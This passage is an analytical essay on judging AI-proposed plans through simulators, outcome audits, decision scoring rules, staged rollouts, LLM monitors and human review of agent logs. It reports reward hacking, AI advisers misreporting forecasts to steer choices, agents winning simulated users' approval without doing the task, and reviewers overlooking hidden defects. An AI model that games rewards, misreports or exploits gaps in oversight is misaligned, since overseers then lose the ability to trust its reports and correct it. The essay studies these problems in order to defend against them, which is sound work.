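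Other researchers have used simulated futures to train models to converse. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow it. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), Bo, Feng and colleagues trained a model to comfort people in distress, using simulations of how a user's feelings and thinking would change over the next few turns. They tried one, two and three turns, because a longer simulation catches delayed effects but also mixes in the effects of later replies. Their model raised the simulated users' average score to 79.1, compared with 66.9 for the best earlier method. The same simulator supplied the training rewards and these scores, so some of the gain may be specific to it, although the researchers also tested the model in other ways.

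### Why the loan experiment came out differently

These results seem to conflict with the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which reward hacking returned once they scored each summary by the decision it led to. When they discuss the shopping study, they classify telling users what they want to hear as single-step reward hacking, and they worry more about the multi-step kind. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep judging steps in advance and to deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as better oversight.

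Both findings can be true because the problems had different sources. The shopping adviser misled customers about the facts, and a simulated purchase exposed the false claim. In the loan experiment, the score was faulty because it counted a decision as right even if it was based on the applicant's nationality. Following the summary through to the decision only predicted that score more accurately.

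Suppose an evaluator has to choose between three plans:

| Plan | Evaluator's forecast | Simulated result, as scored | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oversold | 9 | −10 | −10 |
| Exploits the score | 2 | 9 | −10 |

An evaluator who approves plans in advance picks the oversold one. If the evaluator sees simulated results first, they pick the plan that exploits the score, which they would otherwise have passed over because they could not see why it would do well. An evaluator who judged each plan by the lower of its two figures would pick the honest plan here. This rule would fail if a plan were both oversold and able to exploit the score, and training an AI system on the lower figure would give it some reason to look for such a plan.

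Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, produced many plans of the third kind. They built 72 simulated settings governed by rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes governments or other institutions later closed. A language model wrote plans in ordinary prose, and a second model worked out which actions each plan involved, applied fixed rules about their effects and scored the result. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes, but training led it to find 61% of the since-closed loopholes in the 32 historical settings.

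Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to score plans because people and language models gave inconsistent verdicts when asked directly about a plan's effects on society, where chains of cause and effect are long and poorly specified. The rules made scores more consistent, but they covered only the results the designers had chosen to count, so a plan could earn a high score and still defeat the purpose of the regulation. An evaluator who saw who lost out in the simulation might have rejected such a plan.

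### What each side needs from the simulator

Liang and colleagues' method requires a simulator that ignores what the AI system told the user and is accurate enough to reveal false claims. It also requires evaluators who can recognise a bad result. They expect the method to improve as world models do. Farquhar and colleagues expect a perfect simulator to give an AI system much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning in the real world. An imperfect simulator doesn't reward tricks that depend on something it leaves out. A better simulator would therefore expose more false claims, but it would also reward more tricks in training.

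A system can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, as the planner in the Wall task did. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports that simulated people often agree with an AI system's mistakes, and that the system can learn to win their approval without doing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user kept scoring well with that user while getting worse with others. Agents trained with a more varied simulated user did better with those other users.

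Developers can compare simulated users with real ones. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes training simulators to behave more like real users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when its replies are hard to distinguish from those of the person it imitates. Both approaches depend on records of how people responded.

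### Simulating a medicine

In the shopping experiment, the adviser could describe the televisions but not change them. An AI system that proposes a medicine also designs it. Developers can keep the system's description of the medicine out of the simulator's prompt, but they have to include the DNA sequence they want to simulate. So the independence condition protects evaluators from a misleading description, but not from a sequence that happens to exploit an error in the simulator.

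The simulator also has to model the opaque step, which is what the protein does in a living body. The earlier medicine is worth +10 to each patient it helps and −200 to each it injures. Suppose it injures one patient in ten, and the AI system predicts this but reports a rate of one in a hundred to evaluators. A simulator that uses the true rate exposes the false claim, and training penalises it. But if the simulator also uses one in a hundred, evaluators approve the medicine, as they would without a simulation. The simulated results favour rejection only if the simulator's injury rate is above about 4.8%.

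Evaluators can go wrong even with a perfect simulator if they see one simulated patient at a time. Suppose they compare this medicine with a milder one that is worth +5 to everybody. In 90% of the comparisons, the patient on the stronger medicine does better. A reward model trained on those choices would rate the stronger medicine higher, although it is worth −11 on average, because each choice records only which patient did better, not by how much. Showing evaluators a thousand simulated patients at once would avoid this, since they would see about a hundred injured patients.

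The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a comparison between two AI systems can be off because it stops after N steps. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and later steps are discounted by γ, the limit is

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With yearly steps and γ at 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. Stopping the simulation after one year can distort the comparison by up to 8.1, and stopping after thirty years by up to 0.4. Damage in the third year is therefore a good reason to simulate more than one year. But these limits cover only what happens after the simulation stops, not mistakes in the years evaluators see, and a longer simulation has more steps where the model can make mistakes.

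Liang and colleagues say that long, many-stage processes may need a more elaborate simulation than theirs. For a new protein, researchers lack data. They could check the simulated shoppers against 30 people per scenario in an afternoon, but checking a simulated heart after three years on the medicine requires someone to take it for three years.

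## Auditing what happened after a plan has run

Once patients have taken a medicine for three years, evaluators can see how it affected their hearts over that time without simulating anything. Suppose they are unsure whether the medicine injures one patient in a hundred or one in ten. If five of the first 50 patients are injured, that result is about 1,400 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The evaluators can then withdraw the medicine without knowing what the protein does in the body.

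Real results can also expose mistakes that every forecast shared. Two world models trained on the same faulty data may make the same wrong forecast, and a misleading summary may persuade every reviewer, but neither changes what happens to the patients. Evaluators can use results from many similar plans to estimate how large their forecasting errors usually are. They need this estimate to correct the forecast for the best-looking plan.

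### Late, permanent and ambiguous results

If a medicine's damage appears only in the third year of use, and 1,000 new patients start it every month, at least 24,000 will have started it before the first injury. Evaluators who can't wait rely on early measurements that usually track the outcome they care about. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that such measurements can be dangerously misleading. Doctors had been giving two drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

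By the time an audit finds a harm, the harm may be permanent, and the audit can then protect only later patients. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it or to benefit from the findings.

Results also have many causes. Suppose 4% of similar patients would develop heart damage within three years without the medicine, and 5% would with it. Nobody could tell from a single patient's record whether the medicine caused the damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to randomly assign about 6,700 patients to take the medicine and another 6,700 to go without it. The café owner has only one chain, so they cannot make such a comparison for a price cut in every branch.

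An audit also covers only what someone decided to record. If doctors measure tumours and take blood samples but never scan patients' hearts, they may mistake slow heart damage for ordinary tiredness. Training can make this worse, because a system rewarded for good audit results gets no reward for avoiding a harm the audit leaves out, and is rewarded for causing it when that improves a result the audit includes.

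### Why an adviser may misreport the plan that nobody chooses

Evaluators see only the outcome of the plan they chose, not the outcomes the other plans would have had. This can give an adviser a reason to lie, even if the adviser cares only about making accurate forecasts.

Suppose the owner of the café chain is choosing between a price cut, which has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a loyalty card, which has a 10% chance. An AI adviser knows both figures. After the owner has tried one of the plans, the adviser receives a score of

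1 − (p − x)²

where p is the probability of success it reported for that plan, and x is 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a single plan, this is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honesty.

If the adviser is honest about both plans, the owner chooses the price cut and the adviser's average score is 0.75. If it reports only a 5% chance of success for the price cut, the owner chooses the loyalty card. The adviser's honest forecast for the card then scores 0.91 on average, because a likely failure is easy to predict. Nobody scores the false forecast for the price cut, because the owner never tries it. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives an extreme case in which the adviser prefers a plan that is certain to turn out badly to a better one with an uncertain result.

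The same problem affects *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Experts forecast the results of every option, and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for A and 80% for B. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. Experts earn money by improving the market's forecast for whoever gets the job, so this expert earns nothing if the manager hires B. The expert can get A hired by pretending that B is incompetent, and then collect the reward for correcting A's forecast.

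Chen and colleagues prove that scoring can make honesty about every option the only best choice for each forecast if, and only if, every option has some chance of being picked. Their method divides the score for the chosen plan by the probability of choosing it. If the owner picks the better-looking café plan 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, an honest adviser's average score is

0.95 × (0.75/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.91/0.05) = 1.66

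The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. Reporting 5% for the price cut now reduces the average to 1.46.

But the owner has to carry out the worse-looking plan one time in twenty. If they reduce this to one time in 10,000, they have to multiply that plan's score by 10,000, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. No sensible evaluator would agree to any chance of releasing a dangerous microbe just to keep an adviser honest.

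Other schemes avoid the random choice by asking the adviser for less information. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision maker can often get a single expert to name the best option honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any scoring rule that reliably rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project, which pay more the better the project turns out. An adviser with shares has no reason to prefer a predictable failure. However, such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected value, not about the probability of a particular disaster. The shares also pay according to measured results, so if they pay out after a one-year trial, the adviser has no stake in what happens in the third year.

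Evaluators could also score forecasts of something they can observe for every plan, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes. For example, a laboratory could test how tightly two candidate medicines bind, even if only one will go to patients. The adviser would then have a reason to be honest about binding, but binding may reveal little about how a medicine affects the heart.

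An adviser with an incentive to lie may not learn to do so. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simulated advisers learned by trial and error while the decision maker always picked the option that looked best. Most learned to report accurately, but some learned to underreport selectively. Advisers may also care which plan is chosen, like a consultant who would be paid to carry out one of them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for such cases.

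### Scoring two advisers against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) removes the reward for steering the choice by using two advisers and giving each its own score minus the other's. If both are honest about the café plans, each averages zero whichever plan the owner picks, so neither gains from making the choice more predictable.

The owner can believe the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one adviser falsely reports 5% for the price cut and the other reports 50%, the owner still chooses the price cut. The liar then averages 0.55 − 0.75 = −0.20. If an adviser instead exaggerates the loyalty card's chances until the owner chooses it, the card will probably fail and the honest adviser will outscore the liar.

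Hudson proves that under this arrangement, whenever each adviser is doing the best it can against the other, the decision maker picks the best plan and both advisers are honest about it. The decision maker never has to try a catastrophic plan. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained only for accuracy learned to manipulate the choice, and their users ended up worse off. Models trained under Hudson's arrangement did not learn to do this, and the same training removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it.

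The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. If two AI systems share a mistake about the heart, competing gives neither a reason to correct it. Also, nobody can calculate the scores until the outcome is known.

All these rules require the decision maker to know which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies how to get advisers to supply that list. In the paper's example, a company is deciding whether to replace its software. The company values exceeding the software's target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. With the full forecast, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45, so the company should keep the old one. But most of the new software's failures are major. If an adviser reports only the chance of "failure", and the company assumes that minor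 and major failures are equally likely, the new software appears better, with an expected value of 7.8 against 7.1 for the old.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always give a single adviser a strict incentive to provide the simplest list that includes everything relevant. The company cannot tell a short, complete list from one that leaves something out. With two advisers, the second can split any item on the first one's list. If the split changes the company's decision, the second adviser gains and the first loses, so the first does best to include every distinction that would change the decision.

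This could help with harms that nobody has thought to measure. If either of two AI systems foresaw heart damage in the third year, that system would have a reason to put the damage on the list, and evaluators could arrange heart scans. The evaluators would need to understand the harm once a system had listed it. A harm that neither system foresaw would still be missing from the list.

### What a clean record shows

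If each run of a plan has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. That is why, in the earlier example, 300 patients without heart damage allowed 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n.

If evaluators audit 300 runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. That may be good enough if failures do little harm, but it gives little assurance against a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. At a failure rate of 1%, another 300 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. To be 95% confident that the next 1,000 runs have at most a 1% chance of including a catastrophe, evaluators would need about 300,000 runs without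 one.

Audits of past runs also help predict future runs only if the runs are similar. If a hostile AI system took 300 harmless actions, evaluators would still know little about what it would do with an opportunity it had not had before.

Near misses can provide more information than a clean record. If a disaster happens only when two safeguards fail together, and each fails about once in a hundred runs, 300 runs will probably include several single failures to study. Evaluators can't multiply the two rates to get a disaster rate of one in 10,000, though, because one cause may disable both safeguards.

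### Carrying out a plan in stages

Evaluators can get some of the benefit of hindsight before committing to a whole plan. They carry out a small part, observe what happens and then decide whether to continue. Each stage turns an opaque step into one they have observed, at least for the people and the period it covered. For the new medicine, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What evaluators can observe | When they stop | What they still don't know |
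|---|---|---|---|
| Test the protein against its target and against proteins found in the heart | What it binds in the laboratory | It binds strongly to a heart protein | What it does in a living body |
| Treat 18 patients, one after another | Severe and early reactions | Two patients suffer heart damage | Rarer or later harm |
| Treat 300 patients, alongside a comparison group | More common harms in the first year | Ten patients suffer heart damage | Harm after the first year |
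| Follow the same patients for two more years before treating others | Damage in the second and third years | The total reaches ten | Harm that is rarer or takes longer still |

Evaluators should set these stopping rules in advance, because people who have already invested in a plan are tempted to explain away bad results. The rules have to allow for some bad luck but still stop a dangerous medicine. If the medicine injures one patient in ten and the damage appears quickly, the rule for the 18-patient trial has about a 55% chance of stopping it. If it injures one in a hundred, the chance is about 1.4%. The 300-patient stage would almost certainly stop a medicine with the higher injury rate, and would wrongly stop one with the lower rate about once in a thousand trials.

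Staging also limits the damage when harm appears late. If the medicine injures one patient in ten, but only in the third year, all 300 patients will have taken it before anyone finds out, and about 30 will be injured. Without the pause, 24,000 patients would have started the medicine by then, and about 2,400 of them would be injured. But if the medicine turns out to be safe, patients it could have helped will have waited three years for it.

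Reversible first steps work in a similar way. A software agent can make its changes to a copy of a database, and the owner of the café chain can put prices back up after a month. But a small first step may not set off the process that causes the harm, as with the price cut in three branches. And a plan whose effects spread by themselves, such as releasing a microbe, has no small first step.

### Finding mistakes in finished work

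Reviewers may overlook a harm even when they have a complete record right away. Researchers have studied this with AI agents that work on computers, because reviewers can inspect every step the agents took.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its actions with screenshots. In the first study, they asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

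The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

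In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The new display raised the share of correct judgements only from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, participants took less time to catch an error (230 seconds on average instead of 271), but they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

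*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look for mistakes when nothing appears to be wrong. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

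In 65 of the 71 tasks, they tried to check the code beyond running the automatic checks, but only 35 of those attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but did not realise what it meant. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, an auditor who reads every tumour measurement in a trial will not learn from them whether the treatment damaged the heart.

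Feedback on earlier results seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw which of their programs really worked. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

People may also be more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone auditing a reliable system, because most of what they review will be correct.

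Long periods of review may also wear down the reviewer's skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. The paper also warns that training agents on the reactions of people who have stopped checking properly could reinforce the problem.

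AI systems could point reviewers to the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight language models as monitors of long software tasks. In one of their three tests, each monitor read the record of a real session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done, and had to find the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. The best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions when working from the ordinary record.

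The researchers then organised the record into a graph that links what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. With the graph, the best models reached 61%. Longer records were harder to monitor. For three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary record fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest, and the graph recovered about 11 points of that loss.

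Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one of them, data meant for testing a model had leaked into its training and produced an apparent improvement. Codex told the user about the key problem in all five cases with the added review and in none without it. These cases were selected, however, and the larger tests measured the monitors' accuracy, not whether they helped people make better decisions. The method also needs evidence that is already in the record, so it would miss heart damage that has yet to appear.

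### When an agent acts too often for people to intervene

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that better reviewing cannot solve the problem for agents that act continuously. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may find a harm after it has built up. For example, the secretary might damage the group's reputation by declining nearly all journalists' requests for a year, even though declining any one of them would do no damage.

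They conclude that people should exercise more of their control before the agent starts. The head of the group would write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she would inspect the results and revise the instructions. She would be answerable for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

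The argument about the burden of checking every action is persuasive, but writing good instructions also requires foresight. The head of the group can tell the agent to ask before it declines a journalist because she knows that journalists matter. But nobody could have written a rule about the ozone layer for the designers of early air conditioners. Baum and colleagues accept that people will still need to intervene at times, and they present their approach as an addition to other oversight. For harms that nobody foresaw, their approach depends on the inspection afterwards, which has all the limits of outcome data.

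### Reporting and audit laws

Some US states now require AI developers to disclose some of what goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for such developers if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

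The reporting rules are best suited to sudden events that people quickly connect to an AI model, such as a loss of control that injures people. If a medicine designed by an AI system caused heart damage in the third year of treatment, this would probably not lead to a report, because doctors would first have to trace the damage to the medicine, and the AI system's developer might never hear about it. The Illinois auditors will examine developers, so they may find careless testing or unreported incidents. They are much less likely to find harm from plans that customers carried out, since most of the evidence will be in the records of hospitals and other businesses.
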